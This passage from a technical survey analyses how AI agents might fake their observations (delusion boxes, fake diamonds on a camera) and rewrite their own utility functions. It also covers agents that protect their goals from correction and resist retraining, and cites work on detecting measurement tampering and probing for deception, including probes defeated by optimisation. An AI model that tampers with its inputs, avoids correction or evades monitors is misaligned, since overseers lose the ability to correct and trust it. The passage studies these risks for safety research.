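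Other researchers have used the same quantity to make reward-seeking agents explore. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes BayesExp, which normally pursues reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) instead makes exploratory expeditions with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn from them. Both agents still maximise reward between explorations, so neither is protected against a delusion box, and exploring makes them more likely to find one.

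### Learning that the agent creates for itself

Orseau's argument that an agent can't fake knowledge depends on the agent already knowing what it would put into its environment. An agent with limited computing power may not know this. For example, it could program a delusion box to run a long calculation whose result it can't foresee.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study agents with limited capacity and propose a reward called interactivity. In practice, they measure it as how much lower the agent's prediction errors are than if it stopped learning. A dark room brings no reward because the agent could predict it without further learning, and white noise brings none because learning doesn't help predict it.

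But these agents can give themselves something new to predict by changing how they behave. The researchers also study an idealised agent that has full control over its own experience. That agent can score highly while learning only about itself. Learning indefinitely was also hard in practice. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew.

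In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that an agent driven to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open will seek power even if power brings no extra reward. Their argument is purely theoretical and relies on empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions influence what happens next. Empowerment differs from information gain, since astronomers learn a great deal about stars they can't influence. Still, an agent that learns by experiment would often benefit from more equipment and fewer restrictions.

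### What the protection costs

A designer could add a reward for information to an agent's other goals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over histories, including those of knowledge-seeking agents, and prove that optimal policies exist.

Suppose the utility of the observation-based machine is the number on its panel plus c for each bit it learns about the tank. If it leaves the panel alone and reads the gauge, it expects 9.2 + 0.971c. If it rewires the panel, it gets 10 and learns nothing. It therefore leaves the panel alone if c exceeds about 0.82, and the tank's owner gets the full 9.2.

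If the gauge breaks, the machine can learn about the tank only by leaving it alone and watching the panel, since a patched tank always shows 8:

| Plan without a gauge | Panel | Information | Total | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave alone | 6 | 0.971 | 6 + 0.971c | 6 |
| Rewire | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 or 6 |

The machine now keeps the panel accurate only if c is above about 4.1, and then it leaves the tank unpatched to see whether it leaks. The owner wants it to patch the tank and keep the panel accurate, but no value of c makes it do both.

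The designer also has to decide what counts as information. Suppose the machine guards a long row of tanks and already knows that each leaks with probability 0.4, independently of the others. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's measure treats a leak in any particular tank as noise, because the machine learns nothing new from it about how the environment works. The machine would get no bonus for reading the gauges and would go back to rewiring its panel. If the designer instead counts information about each tank's current state, the bonus never runs out. But if the measure covers other states too, the machine can earn just as much by tossing coins and looking at them.

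Both kinds of bonus also work as intended only if the machine can't edit its own memory. A machine rewarded for certainty could make itself certain by writing a belief into memory. One rewarded for learning could read the gauge, erase the result and read it again, earning another 0.971 bits each time, unless the designer subtracts the information the machine loses by forgetting.

These drawbacks matter least when the agent's job is to gather information. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. That design could suit a probe surveying the seabed for people who will decide later how to use the data, provided they limit what it may damage.

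## Computing utility from a learned model of the world

A bonus for information can outweigh the gain from faking an observation, but it doesn't remove that gain. In 2012 Hibbard proposed removing it by having the agent compute its utility from what its model implies about the world, rather than directly from its observations.

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about how he cares for his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them he believed they were resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judged them reasonably happy without observing it. A film on television gives him many false observations, but he knows it is make-believe, so it doesn't change what he thinks about his dogs. He concluded that his motives apply to his mental model of the world, which he infers from observations, and that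 an artificial agent could work the same way.

### From a history to a score

The agent starts by looking for the computer program that best explains its history h. Each candidate program takes in actions, produces observations, may behave partly at random, and has internal states that the agent doesn't see. The agent chooses the program q with the highest value of

P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q)

The first factor is the probability that q would have produced the agent's observations in response to its actions. The second is larger for shorter programs, as in AIXI. By Bayes' rule, the program with the largest product of the two is the most probable one given the history.

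One of Hibbard's programs outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin produces them with probability 0.125, so the agent will prefer the fair-coin program if it is one bit shorter. If 80 per cent of later observations are 1s, the evidence for the first program grows by about 0.28 bits per observation, which would offset ten extra bits of length after about 36 observations.

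Next, the agent has to find the thing its utility function is about. The designer can't refer to a variable in the program, because the agent hasn't learned the program yet. The utility function therefore contains a description, and an algorithm looks for something in the program that fits it. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, and the description of John Smith might include a name, an address and some photographs.

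Finally, the agent computes the score. The history usually leaves many sequences z of the program's internal states possible, so the agent weights the utility of each by its probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all sequences z

This is model-based utility, with the internal states of a learned program standing in for states of the world.

AIXI averages over all programs that fit its history, while Hibbard's agent keeps only one. Keeping one helps make the utility computable, although there is no known method of finding the best program, so the agent has to settle for a good one. But an agent that plans with a single program treats that program as certain, so it assigns no value to an observation that could show a different program to be correct. The temporary utility function for learning, which Hibbard's agent uses during its training period, helps with this problem.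 Hibbard suggests that in many real settings the agent should keep returning to that function after training.

### A variable the agent never sees

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

- The new s is 1 if the old r and v were different, and 0 if they were the same. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value.
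- The new r is the old s.
- The new v is the old r.

Without the noise, the variables repeat a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | s (on a sensor) | r (hidden) | v (on a sensor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only other combination, all zeros, repeats itself until the noise breaks it.

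One sensor shows s and another shows v. The agent can turn on a delusion box, which makes both sensors show whatever the agent chooses. At each step the agent names a value, 0 or 1, and its utility is 1 if that value equals r, the variable that neither sensor shows. The agent can't determine r from its current observation alone. For example, the sensors show 1 and 0 at both step 1 and step 4, but r is 0 at step 1 and 1 at step 4.

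During training, the agent can discover that a third variable exists. The same pair of readings leads to different pairs at different times, so two variables can't explain the sequence. If the agent fakes its readings for a few steps and then stops, the cycle has usually continued in the meantime, so it must depend on something other than the readings. Hibbard wrote a short program to check 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the seven steps. He presents this as an argument, not a proof, because the noise could correlate with the agent's actions by chance and suggest a false rule. This becomes less likely as the training period gets longer.

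The agent also learns how the box works. According to its model, the sensors show s and v when the box is off, and only the agent's own choices when it is on.

### Why the agent leaves the box off

Let P be the agent's probability that r is 1. Naming 1 brings an expected utility of P, and naming 0 brings 1 − P, so the best it can do is

max(P, 1 − P)

This is 1 if the agent is certain of r, and 0.5 if it has no idea. The sensor readings don't appear in the formula, so a reading of 1 doesn't in itself raise the score. Faking the readings can affect the score only by changing how well the agent can estimate r, and the agent's model predicts that faking them will make the agent's estimates worse.

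Faking makes the agent only slightly less accurate at first. Since r always takes the previous value of s, an agent that saw s one step ago knows r for certain. (Hibbard's book says the agent is right 99 per cent of the time, but his equations make it right every time.) If it faked its readings at that step, it has to predict s from the rules, which are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so a single faked step lowers its chance of being right by 0.01. After seven faked steps in a row, the agent would be right roughly 96 per cent of the time, and after 70, roughly 72 per cent. Eventually it would do no better than guessing. Since faking makes the agent less accurate and has no benefit, the agent leaves the box off.

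This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents had utility functions that used only observations. Hibbard's function also uses actions, so the agent can take into account that it has switched the box on.

### A variable the agent does see

In the second example, s takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent has one sensor, which shows s unless the agent fakes it, and its utility is 1 if it correctly guesses the next value of s. An agent that looks can be sure of the next value three times out of four and has to guess the other time, so in the long run it earns

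3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

per step. An agent that always fakes its reading earns 0.5. (Both figures assume that the agent sees the current value before it guesses the next. If it has to guess before it gets that step's reading, as in Hibbard's formal framework, honest observation earns 0.75.)

A small change to the utility function would reverse the result. If the agent scored 1 for correctly guessing the next sensor reading, it could guess 1, set the sensor to show 1, and earn a perfect score at every step. Hibbard's agent can't do this because its description refers to the variable in the environment. The agent can tell this variable apart from the reading because, when it fakes the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the sensor returns to the value it showed before.

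However, this example supports his conclusion less strongly than the first. An agent that knows the schedule needs to look only one time in four, right after s changes, and can fake the other three readings without losing utility. Hibbard compares only looking all the time with faking all the time, but an agent that mixes the two would get the same 0.875 as one that always looks.

### Beyond the two examples

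Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no proof for any broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent's actions affect only its sensors and its score, not the environment.

Everitt and Hutter later proved a simple general result for an agent that takes one action. They split the state of the world into the condition d of the agent's sensors and everything else, e. Suppose the utility depends only on e. Then

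V(a) = Σ P(e, d | a) · u(e), summed over all e and d
= Σ P(e | a) · u(e), summed over all e

The condition of the sensors does not affect the utility, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with them as an end in itself. If tampering can change the utility of a state by at most some small amount ε, the value of an action can also change by at most ε.

The result depends on what the utility function describes. Everitt and Hutter point out that "the sensor shows 1" is also a fact about the state of the world, and an agent that gives high utility to that fact will jam its sensor. So even when utility is computed from a model, the utility function has to describe something other than the agent's own inputs.

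Wyeth and Hutter say that their general theory of utility functions covers Hibbard's, but knowing that an optimal policy exists doesn't tell us whether it uses a delusion box. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a related problem, in which agents can't perceive their reward but can estimate it through a possibly costly experiment. It derives a limit on how far such an agent falls short of the best policy.

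Everitt and Hutter's theorem explains why a model-based agent gains nothing directly from a false reading, but not why it would want a true one. Hibbard thinks the agent does in general have a reason to want one, because it has to refine the probabilities in its utility formula and can do so only by continuing to observe.

Hibbard allows one exception. If the world is deterministic and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, the utility function gives the agent no reason to prefer further observation. For example, if the first example had no noise, an agent that had learned the rules and its place in the cycle could give the correct value of r forever without observing anything further. But Hibbard argues that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly.

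That reply doesn't quite answer the problem, because the agent's reason to look depends on whether it is uncertain about the particular thing it cares about. If its utility depends on whether a letter arrived yesterday, and it already knows the answer, randomness elsewhere gives it no reason to look again. An agent in a deterministic world may still have a lot to learn by looking if it hasn't fully worked out that world.

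### When no decision depends on the hidden variable

Both of Hibbard's examples score the agent on a guess, so better information always leads to a better action. The result changes if utility in the first example is instead 1 whenever r is 1, regardless of what the agent names. In the long run, r is 1 half the time. An agent that looks will be certain of r at each step, and will compute a score of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. An agent that fakes its readings for long enough will compute about 0.5 at every step. Both expect the same average, so the agent has no reason to prefer real readings to fake ones, or the reverse.

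Hibbard's general reason therefore needs the same condition as Good's theorem, that sharper probabilities raise expected utility only if they can change how the agent acts.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give an exact test for this. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what, and what the agent can see before each decision. An observation is useless to a decision if, given everything else the agent sees at that point, it carries no information about any utility that the decision can influence. Removing the arrow for one useless observation may make another useless, so one repeats the process until nothing more can go. They proved that an observation can have positive value, for at least some choice of probabilities and utilities, exactly when its arrow remains.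 The proof covers agents that make several decisions, as long as the agent can choose each one well without knowing what rules it followed for earlier ones.

Their simplest case is a smaller version of Hibbard's first example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent scores 1 for matching it. Its expected score is 1 if it can see the bit and 0.5 if it can't. In the altered version of Hibbard's example, no decision affects the utility, so no arrows for observations remain.

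The same can happen to the machine that guards the tank. If a relay with its own leak detector takes over the patching, a machine that computes its utility from a model of the tank expects 9.2 whether it reads the gauge, ignores it or rewires the panel. Any small advantage, such as saving electricity by switching the gauge off, will then decide what it does. Even when a decision depends on what the agent observes, its incentive to observe accurately can be weak. In Hibbard's first example, a side benefit of just over 0.01 would make the agent fake a step.

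An agent with a long future can rarely be sure that an observation will never be useful, so exact ties may be uncommon, but they are possible in the kind of case that inspired Hibbard. If he can feed his dogs or call a vet, he has a reason to find out how they are. If he is far away and can't do anything for them, his formula ranks a true report and a comforting forgery equally. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how to define human values for an AI system, describes a similar case, in which someone hopes that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, but may never find out. Many people would want to know the truth even if they couldn't act on it. A designer who wanted an agent to share that preference would have to add it separately.

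### Finding the right thing in the model

Hibbard's method also requires the description to fit exactly one thing in the learned model. Small changes to the first example can prevent this. If the sensor for v were missing, "the variable that neither sensor shows" would fit both r and v. If there were a third sensor for r, the description would fit nothing. The agent would then fail, or keep learning in case a match turned up.

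How serious this problem is depends on how much the designer knows about the environment in advance. For chess, the designer can write the whole model and define utility on it directly. Hibbard accepts that model-based utility is impossible for an environment about which nothing is known. He places the physical world between these cases, and expects designers to know enough about people, businesses or pollution to write descriptions that will match parts of the learned model. He assumes a suitable matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe one.

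The model may leave out what the designer cares about. A commenter on *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility*, a forum post about AIXI, notes that such agents select their approximations of the world to predict sensory inputs rather than to get utilities right. Hibbard's agent learns about r only because r becomes v one step later and then appears on a sensor. If the environment had a fourth variable that never affected the sensors, the shortest program would omit it, and a utility function about that variable would refer to nothing in the model. The designer's own picture of the world can also be wrong, and *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

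The designer also can't always check the match by inspecting the model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) points out that programmers who assign utilities by hand need to understand how the agent divides up the world. They usually do if they designed those divisions, but may not if the agent learned them. Everitt and Hutter raise the same difficulty for neural networks.

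Recent work on learned models suggests that this is a practical problem. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that the variables relevant to a task may remain entangled with irrelevant ones. *DSReg* (2026) presents a method for separating learned variables that each mix several real ones, such as position and velocity. It states that this mixing can occur even when the model contains the full state of the world.

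Hibbard's first example shows what such a mixture could do. Suppose the agent's model replaces r with a variable x, which is 1 when r and v differ and 0 when they match. It can still predict every observation as well as before, because r can be worked out from x and v. An agent with Hibbard's preference for short programs would reject this model because its rules are longer, but a neural network trained to predict observations might learn something like it. Neither sensor shows x, so the description fits only x. The agent would look honestly and name x correctly at every step, and it would compute a perfect score, but in the long run its answers would match r only half the time.

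## How a model-based agent can still deceive itself

An agent that computes its utility from a learned model gains nothing directly from a false reading. But its score still depends on the model and the utility function, and an agent that can edit its own software could change either. Even without such changes, the utility function can misread the model. The agent can then compute a high score while neglecting its task, even if its sensors work perfectly.

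### Fake diamonds on the camera

Everitt and colleagues study the problem in the grid where an agent gets reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area and can add fake ones to its view. Each fake stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The view has room for four fakes, and trying to add a fifth removes them all.

A model-based agent can still deceive itself by tampering with the reward function's inputs. The reward function is intact, but its inputs no longer match the world in the way its designers assumed. Some changes to the inputs are harmless, such as those caused by the agent turning its head. A change becomes tampering when the agent pushes the match between the inputs and the world outside the range the designers intended.

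To work out when an agent has a reason to tamper, they draw a causal influence diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. The grid contains this chain:

action → condition of the camera → observation → reward

This gives their Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function's inputs.

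Claim 7 is that a suitable reward function always exists if some deterministic policy reliably completes the task. A reward function that takes the whole history as input can depend on every action, so it can reward the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent only for going one step up, one step to the right, and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. A useful reward function has to detect a completed task however the agent completes it.

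Hibbard's model-based utility comes closer to this. The agent sees the grid accurately at first, and it can always remove the pictures from its lens. To predict what it will see after removing them, its model has to track the real diamonds, and a reward function can count those instead of the diamonds in view. But a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so the method works only if observations sometimes reveal how the task is going.

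### When the model changes

Two models can store the same belief in different ways. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might record this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that favours a high first number encourages an agent with the first model to bring about state 1, and an agent with the second model to bring about state 2. Switching models therefore reverses what the reward function encourages, although nothing in the world has changed. Either further training or the agent itself could cause such a switch.

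The machine that guards the tank shows how much this can cost. Suppose its utility function takes the first number to be the probability that the tank is sound, but after retraining, the model puts the probability of a leak first. The machine still reads its accurate gauge:

| Tank | Belief after retraining | How the utility function reads it | What the machine does | Score it computes | Real score |
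|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (0.6) | (0, 1) | Leaking | Patches | 8 | 8 |
| Leaking (0.4) | (1, 0) | Sound | Leaves it alone | 10 | 0 |

On average the machine computes 8.8, but the owner gets only 4.8, down from 9.2 before the retraining. The owner would get more if the machine ignored the gauge and always patched.

Whether a machine would corrupt its model on purpose depends on which model it uses to judge the future. Suppose the machine could install a new model that is always certain the tank is sound. If it counts the score that the new model will compute, it expects 10 and installs the new model. If it uses its present model, it predicts that after the change it would leave every tank alone, which is worth only 6, so it keeps the present model. Everitt and colleagues' design uses the present model throughout.

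Hibbard keeps the choice of model out of the agent's planning. He argues that an agent can't forecast whether another model would predict better, because it would have to use its present model to do so. It therefore has to compare models by how well they explain its past. This separation stops the agent from choosing a model because it is flattering, but only as long as the agent can't interfere with the part of itself that compares models.

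### Planning around the change, or ignoring it

An agent that judges the future with its present model may still expect to act on a different model later. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of handling this.

One agent takes the change into account and, according to Claim 8, may have a reason to preserve its model. If the tank machine foresees the retraining, it expects to score 4.8 per tank afterwards instead of 9.2, so it would give up to 4.4 per tank to prevent the retraining. It could also accept the retraining and rewrite its utility function to match the new order of the numbers, which would keep its expected score at 9.2.

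The other agent plans as though its present model will choose all its later actions. It expects 9.2 with or without the retraining, so it has no reason to prevent or cause it. This is Claim 9, which assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the model and responded to what they found, the agent might have a reason to alter it for their benefit.

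Ignoring the change doesn't make it harmless. The second machine lets the engineers retrain it and then neglects leaking tanks, as the table shows. Its advantage is that the engineers can still notice and correct the mistake. The first machine would protect itself from that mistake, but it might also block a change the engineers had good reason to make.

### Rewriting the goal

An agent could also change its goals instead of its model. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* describes a chess program that plays through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which it has no reason to play well.

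Whether the program types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future, and on whether it foresees that a new utility function will change its behaviour. Let u₀ be its present utility function, uₖ the one it will have k steps from now, and hₖ the history by then. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The paper compares three agents, whose values are roughly

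V_hedonistic = E[Σ γᵏ · uₖ(hₖ)]

V_ignorant = E_present[Σ γᵏ · u₀(hₖ)]

V_realistic = E_actual[Σ γᵏ · u₀(hₖ)]

with each sum running over all future steps k. E_present is an expectation that assumes the agent's present policy will choose every later action. E_actual uses whatever policies the agent will really have after its changes. The hedonistic agent can use either assumption, and the result is the same.

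Suppose the tank machine can install a utility function that always returns 10, and that it would then leave every tank alone, because that action comes first in its list:

| Agent | Expects if it keeps its goal | Expects if it rewrites its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9.2 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Realistic | 9.2 | 6 |

The hedonistic machine rewrites its goal, and the paper proves that hedonistic agents do this in general. If utilities run from 0 to 1, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and a hedonistic agent reaches that maximum by setting its utility to 1 forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10. Afterwards, the agent might care only about survival or be indifferent to being switched off. The paper doesn't determine when each outcome would occur.

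An ignorant agent has no reason either to rewrite its goal or to avoid rewriting it. Its formula doesn't penalize changes to its own workings, so it may damage itself by accident. The paper mentions a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. A rover that assumes its present policy will always be in control can't take that damage into account.

Only the realistic agent both sees that a rewritten goal would lead to worse behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present goal. The paper proves that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Its designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty might also block useful changes.

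The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and what the results will be. It covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may handle other situations badly. It also rules out harmful changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. A realistic chess program whose utility is its reward would refuse to rewrite its goal, but it might still alter the chessboard program to report wins.

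### A safe agent can protect the wrong goal

A realistic agent is safe from its own changes but not from its designers' mistakes. Everitt and colleagues show this with a different version of the grid, in which the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds at first. A user will correct the function if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also reach tiles that directly change the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

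A standard reinforcement-learning agent changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function and foresees that the user will correct that function avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that uses its present reward function but ignores the effect of changes to it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles that alter the function, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

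An ignorant agent doesn't account for changes to its reward function, which makes it careless with its own hardware but also easy to correct. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The training method may influence which kind of agent results. They cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a method that learns from the action an agent actually takes next, tend to produce agents that take changes into account. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available at the next step, may produce agents that ignore them.

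A realistic agent may also protect its mistaken beliefs. Exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, and an agent that is confident in a wrong model expects no long-run benefit to make up for it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* warns that if the designers built in a habit of exploring, the agent may rewrite itself to remove it. The agent would then stop making the observations that could have corrected its model.

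### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard had already proved a similar result in 2012. In his version, the agent chooses two things at each step, an action and the policy that will make its next choice. It evaluates every policy with the same utility function, even if that policy follows a different one. In Proposition 4, he shows that the agent will always choose to keep its current policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point the agent could do strictly better by switching to another policy. Then the other policy must make a better choice than the current one at some later history. But the current policy, by definition, makes the best available choice at every history, including the choice of which policy to use next. So no other policy can do strictly better.

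The result needs three assumptions:

- The agent discounts the future by the same factor at every step.
- The environment can't read or alter the agent's program.
- The agent switches policies only for a strict improvement.

Ring and Orseau's mortal agents don't satisfy the second assumption, because the environment can overwrite their code. Hibbard defends the last assumption, that ties go to the present policy, by asking why an agent would go to the trouble of changing itself for no gain, but the proof relies on this rule more than his defense suggests. For an ignorant agent, every self-modification is a tie, so the rule would stop it from modifying itself too, even though it still wouldn't understand the danger. The 2016 result drops the rule and shows that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes however it breaks ties.

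Proposition 4 applies to agents with any utility function, as Hibbard notes, so it doesn't depend on his model-based proposal. A machine whose utility is the number on its panel would also keep its utility function, and would rewire the panel to raise that number.

### When the utility function misreads a belief

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that preserves both its model and its goal may still be able to raise its score by entering a belief state that the reward function misinterprets. It can do this without tampering with anything or believing anything false.

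For example, engineers might train a small neural network to read the tank machine's belief and report whether the tank is sound. If every sound tank in the training data stood on a dry floor, the network may have learned to detect a dry floor instead. The machine could then drain the tank and correctly believe that the tank was empty and the floor was dry, but the network would report that the tank was sound.

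Everitt and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this problem. If the agent has no reason to tamper with its model, its beliefs keep a stable relationship to the world, so a good enough reward function could learn to interpret them. But the designers can't tell from that stability whether their reward function has learned the right interpretation, and the machine in the example will look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

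*The Pointers Problem* describes a similar failure in which a person, rather than the agent, misreads the world. An AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that the person objects to mass killings only when they appear in the news. It would then act on the person's estimate of how good a world is and ignore how good that world actually is.

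Asking the person to rank the system's possible actions instead might not help. They might not be able to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their picture of the world at all. The essay's example is explaining genetic engineering to a premodern thinker.

### When a better model has no place for the goal

Hibbard expects agents to keep learning after training, and accepts that a description in the utility function may come to match a different part of the model as they do. Sometimes nothing in the improved model will match it. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. An agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts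 a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

An agent could avoid the crisis by valuing only its observations, because the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc instead tries to translate the utility function from the old model to the new one. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

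The method searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction. A good pair lets either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the other model, predicts the result of a step there and translates back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would from a direct prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. A program improved random starting guesses step by step, and the best result from ten runs was this:

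| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

The translation is less obviously right for other goals. Suppose the agent originally wanted to stand in cell 3. The new cell 4 then gets a utility of 1 and the new cell 3 gets about 0.5, so the agent goes to the cell next to the right-hand end. That would be a mistake if the designer had meant "two steps from the left-hand end". Both descriptions fit cell 3 in the old corridor, so the old utility function can't settle which one the designer meant.

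De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The paper also suggests that programmers could specify a whole family of possible models and translate the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on. This would also keep the agent from choosing its own translation. An agent that did choose, and counted the score it would get afterwards, could pick a translation that made its present situation look perfect, as the hedonistic agent does with its goal.

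Some concepts are more likely than others to carry over from one model to another. *The Pointers Problem* argues that even an alien or an AI system with a radically different model could recognise trees, because trees share a pattern that occurs in many places, and studying one tree provides information about the rest. No such pattern corresponds to ghosts. An AI system that reasons with a person's own model may predict the world badly, but if it uses a better model, some of the person's values may no longer refer to anything in that model.

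### Reading what a model knows about its sensors

Designers may not need to translate every concept in a model if they can find where it represents whether someone has tampered with its sensors. A model that accurately predicts faked readings probably has to represent, in some form, how they were faked.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four sets of texts for testing methods that look for this knowledge. One set consists of short Python programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Part of each program acts as a robber and part as a protector. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves behind a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to give the right answers for a diamond,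 so all three indicate a diamond that isn't there.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself, using 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive although the diamond is gone, and the detector is not given labels identifying these programs. The trusted programs alone are not enough to teach it the difference, because "the diamond is there" and "every measurement is positive" fit them equally well. The researchers' methods did better than simple baselines on most of the four sets, but left considerable room for improvement.

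These tests use tampering that people or another AI system wrote into the texts, so they don't show whether the methods would work on a model that had learned to tamper on its own. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a broader approach that uses a model's internal features to flag cases unlike those in its training. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

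Asking a model whether it has been tampered with is unlikely to be enough. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered the answers of 19 language models while they were writing them. Surprisal rose after the change in all 19, meaning that the models gave a lower probability to the text that followed, but almost none of them reported interference. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models were not clearly better at noticing. The experiment changed the models' own words rather than a sensor reading. Also, a rise in surprisal shows only that something unexpected happened, not that the model represented it as tampering.

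Researchers have had more success with a related problem, detecting when a model is being deceptive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still consider this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a probe with those error rates would flag about 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones in every 100,000.

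A probe may also stop working if something optimises against it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that adjusted a model's internal activity until probes detected none of its harmful behaviour, although the behaviour continued. Engineers who used a probe's output as a reward could cause the same problem by accident, since training would favour any internal activity that the probe wrongly classified as honest.

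## Agents that learn their goals and can choose the evidence

A designer who can't write down the right utility function could build an agent that starts out uncertain about its goal and learns it from people. This agent can correct mistakes that a fixed utility function would preserve. But what it learns about its goal also affects how high it can score, which gives it a new reason to prefer some evidence over other evidence.

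Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in 2011. It gives a probability to each of many candidate utility functions and revises those probabilities as its history grows. To choose an action, as the forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent looks at every history that could follow and scores each one with the probabilities it would then give to the candidates:

V(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) · Σ P(u | h′) · u(h′), summed over all future histories h′ and candidates u

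An action can raise V by producing outcomes that the candidates score highly, or by leading to a history in which the agent gives more weight to candidates that are easy to satisfy. How the designer sets the weights P(u | h′) determines whether the second is possible.

### A convenient answer

Suppose an agent can do one of two tasks, and its owner is equally likely to want either. Doing the task the owner wants earns a reward of 10 if it is the easy one and 4 if it is the hard one. Doing the other task earns nothing. Before it starts, the agent can ask one of two people which task the owner wants, without reducing the reward. One person knows and answers honestly, and the other always says "easy".

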